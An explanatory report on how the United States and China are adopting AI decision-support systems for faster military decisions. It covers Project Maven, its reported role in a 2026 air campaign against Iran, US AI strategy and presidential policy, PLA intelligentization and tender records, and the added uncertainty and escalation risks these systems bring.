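# Faster Military Decisions with AI: The Pressure to Adopt It and the Uncertainty It Adds

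## The dilemma and the ideas needed to understand it

Militaries use artificial intelligence (AI) to help commanders and political leaders find out what is happening in a conflict, weigh their options and give orders in time. They want decision advantage, which is the ability to understand a situation, decide and act sooner or better than an opponent. Strategists in the United States and China expect this advantage to be decisive in a future war, and both countries are adopting AI to get it. Much of the software consists of decision-support systems, which gather, analyse or rank information and options for a human who decides.

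Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim described this dilemma in *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, a 2023 brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Leaders want AI to reduce their uncertainty about the battlefield, the enemy's intentions and capabilities, and how well their own side could withstand an attack. But every AI system is vulnerable to technical failure, meaning any wrong or unintended output, whether caused by error, unfamiliar conditions or enemy interference. Nobody can predict exactly when a failure will happen or what it will lead to, so leaders who rely on AI to reduce uncertainty also add a new source of it.

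AI can add uncertainty and still leave commanders better off. A headquarters that knew almost nothing about a stretch of enemy coast may well be better informed once software sorts satellite images of it, even if the software sometimes fails. But the new uncertainty is harder to see. A staff that has lost track of the enemy's submarines usually knows it and can plan around the gap, whereas a wrong output can look just like a right one on the screen. Engineers cannot simply remove the failures, because the tools for making a system more robust tend to reduce its performance in other respects, according to the CSET brief. Whether AI's benefits justify the new uncertainty will therefore depend on the task.

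### One decision, from sensor to order

A hypothetical country keeps a brigade of mobile missile launchers at a base near the coast. One morning, its neighbour's satellite photographs the base with most of the launchers missing.

The neighbour has been collecting far more satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted radio traffic and reports from ships than its analysts can look at. It uses AI from this first stage. Image-recognition software counts the launchers, and other software merges reports from several sensors into one position on a map.

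Someone then has to work out why the base is empty. The launchers may be on exercise or in repair, or their owner may be dispersing them because it plans to fire them or fears an attack on them. Software can flag the absence as unusual by comparing it with the base's past pattern, and a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) can summarize fifty reports in a page, but neither output establishes why the launchers left. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Dennis Phua separates detecting activity from judging intent, and thinks judging intent is much harder to speed up. His example is China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024. Taiwan could report the ships and aircraft, but their presence could still plausibly be read as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for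 conflict.

The staff then recommends possible courses of action, such as moving ships out of range, raising the alert level, consulting an ally, or striking the launchers before they fire. AI can generate these options, rank them, match weapons to targets and estimate each plan's chance of success. A commander, or in a grave case a head of government, decides. This step doesn't require software, but by then software has selected or shaped most of what the commander sees. Finally, the forces act, often using AI to route supplies or steer drones, and the other country's sensors detect the result.

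Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sorted the uses of AI that governments and vendors have proposed into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. They also found that vendors' products tend to mix these uses. This matters a good deal for the missing launchers, because finding a launcher in a photograph and forecasting an attack differ greatly in difficulty, yet a commander may see the results of both on the same screen.

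### The decision cycle, and why its speed is relative

Officers usually shorten this sequence to observe, orient, decide and act, known as the OODA loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, developed it. Observing corresponds to collecting. Orienting means interpreting new observations by fitting them to what one already believes.

Boyd thought he saw the same thing in the dogfights between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 jets over Korea, in Israel's raid on Entebbe in 1976 and in the German defeat of France in 1940. Richards (2017), in *The Essence of Strategy*, reproduces the briefing charts where Boyd explained the mechanism. A force that works at a faster tempo than its adversary, or gets "inside" the adversary's loop, becomes hard to read. The adversary's mental picture cannot keep up with events, and confusion and disorder follow. Price (2023) explains this in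 terms of initiative, with the slower side having to observe, orient and decide all over again. The same idea underlies the American plan for joint all-domain command and control, which is meant to link sensors and forces across the services.

Speed in this sense is relative to an opponent's. Suppose one headquarters takes six hours to complete its decision loop and the enemy's takes twelve. By the time the enemy's order reaches its troops, the situation that prompted it has passed. If the enemy then buys software that cuts its loop to three hours, the first headquarters becomes the slower one, even though it still takes six hours. Neither side can therefore settle on a safe pace without knowing the other's.

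Boyd's idea has critics, including some in the military. Luft (2023), in *The OODA Loop and the Half-Beat*, a Canadian officer's essay, observes that many battles would have ended differently if the fastest combatant always won. The definition of decision advantage allows for this objection because it covers deciding better as well as sooner, and these two goals can conflict. Probasco and colleagues cite a rule of thumb, made famous by General Colin Powell, that a commander needs at least 40 percent of the relevant information to decide, and one who waits for more than 70 percent will probably decide too late. Nobody can really measure those percentages, but the rule illustrates that both haste and waiting carry risks. AI is attractive because it seems to offer more of the relevant information in the same amount of time.

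### Why a machine-learning system cannot promise a right answer

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. People can read a rule such as "a launcher is a vehicle longer than twelve metres with eight axles", dispute it and find out where it fails. In machine learning, engineers collect many images, label the ones that contain launchers, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of numerical settings until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. The result is not a written rule for launchers but a very long calculation that turns the pixels of a new image into a score, using patterns that held in the old images.

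The model is therefore a predictor, and its accuracy depends on how closely new cases resemble the ones it learned from. Some predictions will be wrong even for familiar kinds of cases, and a small error rate still produces many mistakes across a very large number of images. A score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean that the model is right nine times in ten, so testers have to check separately how often such predictions are correct.

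AI systems become less reliable when the conditions of their use differ from the data developers used to train or test them. This difference is called distribution shift. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead photographs. A model trained on pictures of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also cite 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail. Only some of these failures are obvious to the user. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, warns that a targeting model trained in one theatre could give confident but wrong outputs in another. War adds to the problem because the enemy has every incentive to make new conditions look different from old ones, or to make a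 decoy look like the real thing.

More and better training data would help with all of that, but not with uncertainty inherent in the event itself. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin would show very precisely that it lands heads half the time, but would not help anyone predict the next toss. Probasco and colleagues use this example to answer a Russian text about AI "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". Where the enemy will move is to some degree uncertain in the same way, and arguably harder to predict than a coin toss, because the enemy may not have decided yet and may change its mind if it learns what the other side expects.

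They compare forecasting uprisings with forecasting the weather. Weather forecasters have vast amounts of data and a good grasp of the physics, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Someone forecasting uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases and no physical laws to work from, and can infer people's intentions only from what they say and do. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a later report on the same theme, says traditional intelligence analysis may be more valuable than an AI forecast when data is that scarce, because analysts can draw on context that never reached a dataset.

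How a system words its predictions also matters. It can display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" or report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. Both statements may rest on the same calculation, but only the second prompts a reader to ask how many past cases there were and whether this one is like them.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further action by a person. A decision-support system instead gives information or advice to a person, who then decides what to do. Probasco and colleagues make the same distinction. They classify software that guides a missile in its last seconds of flight, or steers a swarm of drones, as physical control rather than decision support.

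The main American policy on autonomy in weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They think policymakers have overlooked such software because of a flawed presumption that it leaves human judgement intact.

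*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by the American admiral Brad Cooper that shows both the appeal of the presumption and its weakness. Cooper wrote that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI can turn work that took hours or even days into seconds. That can be entirely true even if the officer who approves a strike has seen only evidence that software picked out. This also makes oversight harder. Investigators at least know where to look when a weapon is autonomous, but AI can contribute to so many steps of a human decision that its exact role is hard to track, as a researcher says in *Q&A*, an interview published by the Canadian peace research organisation Ploughshares.

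### Crisis stability and the three kinds of escalation

A bad decision about the missing launchers would matter most in a crisis, when two governments are close to war but neither has yet chosen it. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first or fears that it must.

It can break down between governments that would both prefer peace. The economist Thomas Schelling called the mechanism the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", and Johnson (2023) applies it to AI in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*. One government worries that the other may strike. The other knows this, and worries that the first will strike out of fear. Each now has a reason to strike first, even though neither wants a war.

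How strong a government's reason to act quickly is depends largely on what it would lose by waiting. If its missiles can survive an attack and still fire, it can wait before responding to an alarming report. If they cannot, it faces what strategists call use-or-lose pressure, the pressure to launch them before they are destroyed. Time matters too, since a leader with an hour to check a warning can discard a false one that a leader with five minutes might act on. These pressures predate AI, and RSIS's commentary calls faster warning a new pressure on an old form of instability.

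The definitions of escalation in general use owe much to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study that Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, wrote for the US Air Force. *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because these thresholds depend partly on the participants' perceptions, one side can cross a threshold it did not know existed. The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation, and each calls for a different precaution.

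| Kind of escalation | What happens | Example | What lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | The conflict grows through an event that no leader ordered or intended | German bombers hit London by mistake in August 1940, and Britain bombed Berlin the next night | Training, discipline and clear rules for the use of force |
| Inadvertent | A deliberate act has effects, or is read in ways, that its authors did not foresee | UN forces advanced into North Korea in 1950, and China entered the war | Learning where the other side's thresholds lie, and stating one's own |
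| Deliberate | A leader knowingly raises the level of conflict, to gain an advantage or for fear of losing the ability to act later | Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War | Deterrence: convincing the leader that escalating will not pay |

Hoffman and Kim's CSET brief links a different kind of AI failure to each of the three kinds of escalation. The RAND paper, however, describes these categories as ideal types that can overlap in practice. AI errors are likely to fit more than one category. Suppose the missing launchers were in a repair shed all along, but software wrongly reported that they were dispersing to fire, and the neighbour's leader ordered a strike. The leader meant to escalate. But the RAND paper holds that a deliberate response to a false report resembles an accident in some ways, and the CSET brief counts bad information from an AI system as a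 path to inadvertent escalation. The government whose base was hit can't see what the software reported. It sees an unprovoked attack and will probably respond to it as one.

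## Why American planners want AI for faster decisions

### More data than analysts, and the prospect of war over Taiwan

American forces collect far more information than their analysts can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that drones in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. It also cites the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite imaging company, who estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's pictures. Navy ships also gather ever more sensor data, and Nextgov's *Navy ops centers need AI to sift through troves of intel data* (2025) describes officers looking for ways to process it without being slowed down.

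Besides the volume of data, analysts had to deal with sensors that fed separate systems in incompatible formats, and they sometimes worked from printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Pentagon's Project Maven, recalls that people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Those figures are a recollection rather than a measurement, but they explain why many officers expect AI to improve decisions as well as speed them up, since analysts have more time to think about the data if software assembles it.

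A war over Taiwan would strain this process much more. Commanders would have to track Chinese ships, aircraft and mobile missile launchers, many of them moving, across a very large area. A ship's recorded position, unlike a building's, may be useless within the hour. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, described American strategy at a December 2025 forum as a "denial defense" that begins at the first island chain, the line of islands running from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. This strategy requires American forces to find and hit an attacker before it reaches its objective.

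Paparo wants AI at every level, according to the transcript in the Reagan Foundation's *Deterrence by Design*. He listed drone swarms for small units, mass data analysis for targeting, and "decision superiority" for senior leaders, by which he means being best able to see, understand, decide and act. He was confident that the United States would win but worried about casualties, which he thought faster decisions and AI that blinds or deceives enemy sensors could reduce. He would rely on machines most heavily for defence and keep humans in charge of offensive operations.

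At the same forum, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the United States was ahead of China in AI companies and chips. But he worried that Beijing can make something a national priority, dictate it from the top and connect its data sets faster than Washington can. His concern is about how quickly China could adopt such systems, and it doesn't establish that a Chinese headquarters already decides faster than an American one. But because speed in war is relative, planners who can't measure the other side's pace have reason to assume it is fast.

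### From Project Maven to CJADC2

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to spot possible targets in hours of drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-integration company, took over and remains the main industry partner. "Maven" is still the name of the whole programme, which includes several AI models for recognising targets. The Maven Smart System is the software platform where officers see the models' output and act on it.

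Since 2019 the Pentagon has also pursued joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), its plan to link the services' sensors and forces. It later renamed the plan CJADC2, adding a C for "combined" because the network should include allies. Achieving this would take many systems, and progress has been uneven. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the work and had not set concrete goals for tracking it.

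Maven has since become central to the plan. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget. He argued that the military needed it to keep its "data-driven decision advantage". He also gave oversight of the system to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for the system and a companion platform for managing battles. The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

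### How the Maven Smart System works

Targeting was a long chain of staff work even before AI. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps, drawing on an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places, such as schools, that forces must not strike. A specialist matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will fly.

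The Maven Smart System shortens several of these stages. It first gathers data, and in 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Computer-vision models then search satellite images and drone video for objects they were trained to recognise, and the software draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst checks the label. The detection appears on a shared map with reports from other sensors and the positions of friendly forces.

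A user can then select a target and ask what could hit it. An algorithm proposes and ranks the available aircraft and weapons, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike and watch its effects from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to require eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand.

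CSIS describes software that ranks the means of attack. Accounts differ on how far it also ranks the targets. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, relays a Washington Post report that in Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, with the help of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Defense One also reports that Maven generates targets, by cross-referencing military databases and other information, but it describes Claude as an interface that coordinates the other components and does not recommend what to strike. Both accounts could be partly right. An officer who types a request to a language model may receive a list that other software produced, and might not know which component made an error in it.

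Language models let officers question the system in ordinary English. They can also search large libraries of intelligence reports, summarize the reports and draft possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. Interpreting intent is far more ambitious than finding patterns, since images don't show intent. Some of the most useful applications may be mundane. Fortune (2026) reported that an American general told Congress his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top-secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so that they could share it with drone operators.

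It is hard to establish how much time all this saves. CSIS cites an estimate from Manson's book that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it another five times faster, but the estimate comes from one unnamed official. According to a more specific comparison from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, about 20 people using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This is good evidence that the software saves labour, but weaker evidence about war against a capable opponent, because an exercise can only partly reproduce an enemy who hides, jams sensors and plants decoys.

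### The speed figures from the Iran campaign

The largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States opened an air campaign against Iran called Operation Epic Fury. Two days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. His remarks are in the transcript of the briefing, the Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Defense Department.)

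Later totals come from CENTCOM, the command that ran the campaign. *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives a count of about 6,000 after 13 days. CENTCOM raised it to more than 11,000 after 29 days, and its 6 April edition gives more than 13,000 after 38 days. The daily averages in the table are based on these rounded totals.

| By the end of | Targets struck so far | Approximate daily average since the previous total |
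|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 13 | About 6,000 | 420 |
| Day 29 | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| Day 38 | More than 13,000 | 220 |

CENTCOM's last figure, 13,000, counts targets, though press reports often call them strikes. One target can take several weapons, and Caine spoke of tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance in the first two days alone. Aircraft, munitions and the supply of worthwhile targets also limit a campaign, so the high count on the first day doesn't directly measure how quickly people decided with AI, and the later decline doesn't mean that the software slowed down.

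Preparation explains a good part of that first day. Caine said it followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets, and he mentioned hundreds of pre-planned targets. His prepared remarks did not mention AI. Staff may well have used Maven during those months, but the public figures don't separate targets that software found from those that analysts had listed long before.

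The right comparison is also unclear. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Yet Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, described the effort as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces could manage about half the scale in 2003 without Maven, the tenfold gain can hardly apply to the total number of targets a campaign can strike. It may apply to a narrower task, such as processing a detection.

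Officials credit AI with a large role. Cooper praised its speed during the campaign, though DefenseScoop noted that he named no system. Stanley tied Maven directly to the 13,000 targets. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that use of the system on classified networks rose by 89 percent from one month to the next. These figures show that staffs used Maven heavily, but not what it contributed, and the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

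The totals don't measure accuracy, because a target is counted whether or not the intelligence behind it was correct. The first day's strikes included one on a school in Minab that killed at least 175 people. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* breaks part of the total down into more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. It also reports critics' claims that overreliance on AI led to targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths. To test those claims, investigators would need to know what share of targets the military misidentified and how that compares with earlier campaigns. Stanley said that mistakes are what worries him about a faster war. He argued that his office tests its algorithms diligently and that people and machines checking each other will make fewer errors than either would alone. That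 is plausible, but the published figures can't confirm it.

### What the 2026 strategy and memorandum require

American policy already favoured speed before the war. On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, usually called the AI Acceleration Strategy, in which Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the military to become an "AI-first" force. He sets up seven "pace-setting projects" and wants first demonstrations within six months. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Another, GenAI.mil, is a platform to give the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading American AI models. A Pentagon official quoted in MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to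 Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) said it brings those models to data that staff could not previously use well.

Hegseth directs the CDAO to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for future purchases. A three-month evaluation would have to start before the release or continue after deployment.

Hegseth also creates a Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can waive the department's own rules, but not testing that Congress requires by law. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wants blockers removed. He says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people intend. He orders the CDAO to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how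 much people use it and how it affects missions, but the unclassified text includes no order to measure how often the systems are wrong.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June, gives more space to reliability. Assurance is one of its four pillars, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must test their AI and ensure that it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The definition of robustness covers performance outside the conditions a system was designed for, a problem known as distribution shift. Under assurance, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly alter a system on which troops depend. By then, the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and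 fully autonomous weapons.

The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several vendors. The Secretary of War (through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence had the same period to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Secretary also had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The existing directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. The 30-day rule for new models comes from Hegseth's strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

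In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its existing programmes continue under the new name, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

### Doubts within the defence community

Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry (2026) support much of this agenda. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, published in the defence journal War on the Rocks, they call the removal of barriers necessary and long overdue. But they complain that the Pentagon has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They write that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of the pace-setting projects and has not commented on their status. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from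 one to eight, without a matching increase in testing facilities, staff or legal capacity.

They also think rushed testing could defeat its own purpose. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, its operators will learn not to trust it and will go back to working without it. This argument is strong because it accepts the Pentagon's aim of wide adoption, which requires tests that give users a reason to rely on the software. Their criticism of NSPM-11 is less exact. The memorandum's public text assigns the testing methods to named officials, although they write that it names no office responsible for assurance, and it does not contain the demand they describe for new models within a month. Their criticism about money is better supported, since Trump made the planned AI test range and research on reliability subject to the availability of funds.

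In October 2026, the GAO reported a similar shortage of staff in the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which had filled three of its ten posts as of February. It also found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete in April. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* (2026), a summary of press coverage of the audit, adds that the department accepted the recommendation to address staffing, but officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what happens next, and experts have urged the renamed frontier AI office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor used to, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

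Other specialists question whether software is what slows decisions. CSET looked at two further uses for Maven-like systems: resupplying artillery with ammunition and planning daily air operations, which now follows a 72-hour cycle. It expects AI to make both faster with fewer people, but found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets at individual units. Harper reported that James Mazol, a Pentagon official, told a defence conference in September that secure computing power was another constraint, because the department can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre.

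A further objection is that measuring time saved misses much of what AI changes. The central argument of *Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) is that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking between people and machines as well as speeding up the old process. An order that takes an hour instead of a day may therefore have had less human thought behind it, or the same amount applied to different questions. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, raises a related concern that militaries may give up human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

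The most basic doubt is whether faster targeting wins wars. Defense One argues that Maven reflects a preference for tactics over strategy, and cites Joshi's judgement that the Iran campaign showed "operational excellence" without a "causal mechanism" connecting the targets to the aims of the war. A military can destroy thousands of targets and still not get the enemy government to do what it wants. Stanley, who praised the 13,000 targets, also asked at the September conference whether American supply chains could sustain that pace for months or years, and said the Pentagon was not yet good at planning for this.

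The Iran campaign is also an uncertain guide to a war over Taiwan, the case that most concerns American planners. Caine reported that cyber and space operations disrupted Iran's communications and sensors at the start, and that American forces had local air superiority within days. American forces also chose when to attack and had prepared many of the targets in advance. If China started the war, American commanders might have none of those advantages, and the Chinese military would try to disrupt the sensors and networks that Maven depends on.

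## Why Chinese planners want AI for faster decisions

### The third stage of modernisation

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives them modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatization connects these through data links and computer networks. In the third stage, intelligentization, the PLA builds AI into sensing, command and weapons. It calls the war it expects to fight with these systems "intelligentized warfare". Kania (2021) found that Chinese military leaders expect AI to become as critical to victory as information technology is now.

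The term "intelligentization" is vague. Xi Jinping told the PLA to speed it up in 2017, but *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war. Outsiders have to piece the idea together from textbooks, journal articles and purchasing documents. The motive is clearer. Chinese officials think that a change in the form of war gives the weaker military a chance to get ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, compared this to overtaking a competitor on a bend.

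### War as a contest between systems

Chinese doctrine is based on a view of modern war called systems confrontation. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018), a RAND study of PLA writings, explains that the PLA sees war as a fight between two "operational systems" rather than two armies. An operational system consists of the headquarters, sensors, weapons, supplies and networks that a side connects for a campaign. Much of the PLA's system doesn't exist in peacetime because the PLA would assemble one to suit each conflict.

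The PLA came to this view by watching American wars. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999, US-led coalitions won without having to annihilate the opposing army. Yugoslavia's forces survived the Kosovo war relatively intact, but the coalition had paralysed the system that directed them. PLA writers concluded that a system achieves more than the sum of its parts when they work together, and less when one of them fails badly.

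The PLA plans to win such a contest through system destruction warfare, and Engstrom found four kinds of target in the Chinese texts: the flow of information, especially the data links that feed headquarters; essential functions such as command and reconnaissance; the physical sites those functions need; and the enemy's timing. For example, if the PLA destroys a missile battery just before its order to fire arrives, the enemy's staff has to notice, find another weapon and issue the order again. APAN's *PLA Systems Warfare*, a US Army description, gives examples from ground combat, including rocket artillery fired at radars and deception aimed at enemy leaders.

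Under this theory, knowing where to strike matters as much as having the weapons. Planners need to work out which link or headquarters the rest of the enemy's system depends on, and hit it before the enemy moves it or finds a way around it. PLA texts therefore treat control of information as the precondition for control of the air, sea and land. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of Chinese military tenders, reports that the Pentagon describes the PLA's "core operational concept" as using AI to help find and strike weak points in an opponent's system.

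The theory also applies to the PLA's own forces. *PLA Systems Attack*, a set of slides by Wuthnow from the US National Defense University, still presents system destruction as a core PLA concept. But it adds that the concept assumes the attacker's own system can keep working. Software that merges reports from satellites, ships and drones depends on data links that an enemy would want to cut. Engstrom also warned that many of the systems he described were aspirational. In 2018 the PLA did not yet consider itself fully mechanized.

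### Untested forces and distrusted officers

American planners share much of this interest in speed, but the PLA has its own reasons for it. The PLA has not fought a war in more than four decades, so its commanders know large-scale combat mainly from exercises. Software that forecasts battles is likely to appeal to commanders with so little combat experience. NDU Press (2025) describes Chinese articles proposing AI that would predict how likely a commander's chosen action is to succeed, suggest changes to risky or ineffective plans, and advise on when to redeploy units.

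Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul report that the PLA also sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps, whose decision-making it does not trust. American officers tend to describe the benefit differently, as giving capable analysts more time to think. If the PLA buys software because it doubts an officer's judgement, it can't safely count on the same officer to notice when the software is wrong, and he may hesitate to overrule a system that his superiors trust more than they trust him.

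According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Chinese theorists believe that cooperation between humans and machines could "immeasurably improve" the PLA's centralised decision-making. AI would appeal to a centralised command because leaders could follow a battle while relying less on what subordinates choose to tell them. Yet Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, thinks centralisation may inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. For example, software that identifies an American ship in two minutes would save very little time if the local commander then had to wait six hours for permission to act.

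The most concrete reason is to find American forces at sea. To invade Taiwan successfully, the PLA Navy would have to track ships and submarines, and American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones. Many of the tenders that Probasco and her co-authors read therefore concern the ocean. Some are for software that combines data from several sensors to follow ships on the surface. Others are for models of ordinary shipping traffic, underwater noise, salinity and temperature. These models have civilian uses, but a navy that knows what a stretch of sea normally sounds like also has a better chance of noticing a submarine in it.

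The PLA also wants AI to help with political judgements. One tender sought software to predict "the future direction" of events, and others wanted tools that analyse news, social media and business data for signs of unrest or political tension. This is much more ambitious than finding a ship, because it involves the same difficulties as forecasting an uprising. Probasco and colleagues add that if Beijing comes to rely on such systems to interpret a crisis, Washington will have to rethink how it sends signals, because software may process them before people do.

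### The battlefield singularity

CNAS (2017), a report from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes how "certain PLA thinkers" in China anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and combat.

Suppose one fleet's software can detect an incoming attack, assign weapons and recommend a response in ten seconds. If officers on the other side take five minutes to approve each step, their orders will keep arriving too late. They could approve whole categories of action in advance and let software choose when to act, but then they would no longer be making each decision. In that sense the singularity is a claim about relative speed, like Boyd's decision loop, with the added claim that people become the slowest part of the loop.

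The idea is more convincing for missile defence, which already leaves little time for discussion, than for a blockade of Taiwan. A decision to blockade can take weeks, and faster software would not shorten the time ships need to cross the sea. The singularity is also not an official forecast. CNAS attributed it only to some thinkers, and observed that the PLA also recognises the importance of people and machines working together. According to NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as central to future war but expect it only in the distant future.

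The Chinese experts Bresnick studied expect emerging technologies to make combat faster, less predictable and more confusing, and they want AI partly to cope with those conditions. If they are right, AI could help create the problems that a military then needs it to manage.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

Tenders give more detail about Chinese plans than speeches do. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset by hand. The tenders cover every domain of war and include target recognition in satellite images and a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small. Many tenders gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was testing prototypes and did not expect each one to succeed.

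McFaul and Bresnick's later article, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026), reports requests for large language models developed by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, and for American chips to run them. The table lists the examples they date to 2025.

| Date | What a PLA unit or laboratory requested | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A cyber training range that works with DeepSeek and other large models | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", among other capabilities |
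| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are under US export controls | Research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling with DeepSeek and Alibaba models |
| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20 chips | Simulating a "demonstration and verification system" |
| August 2025 | A system built on a DeepSeek model | Translation, question answering, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images |

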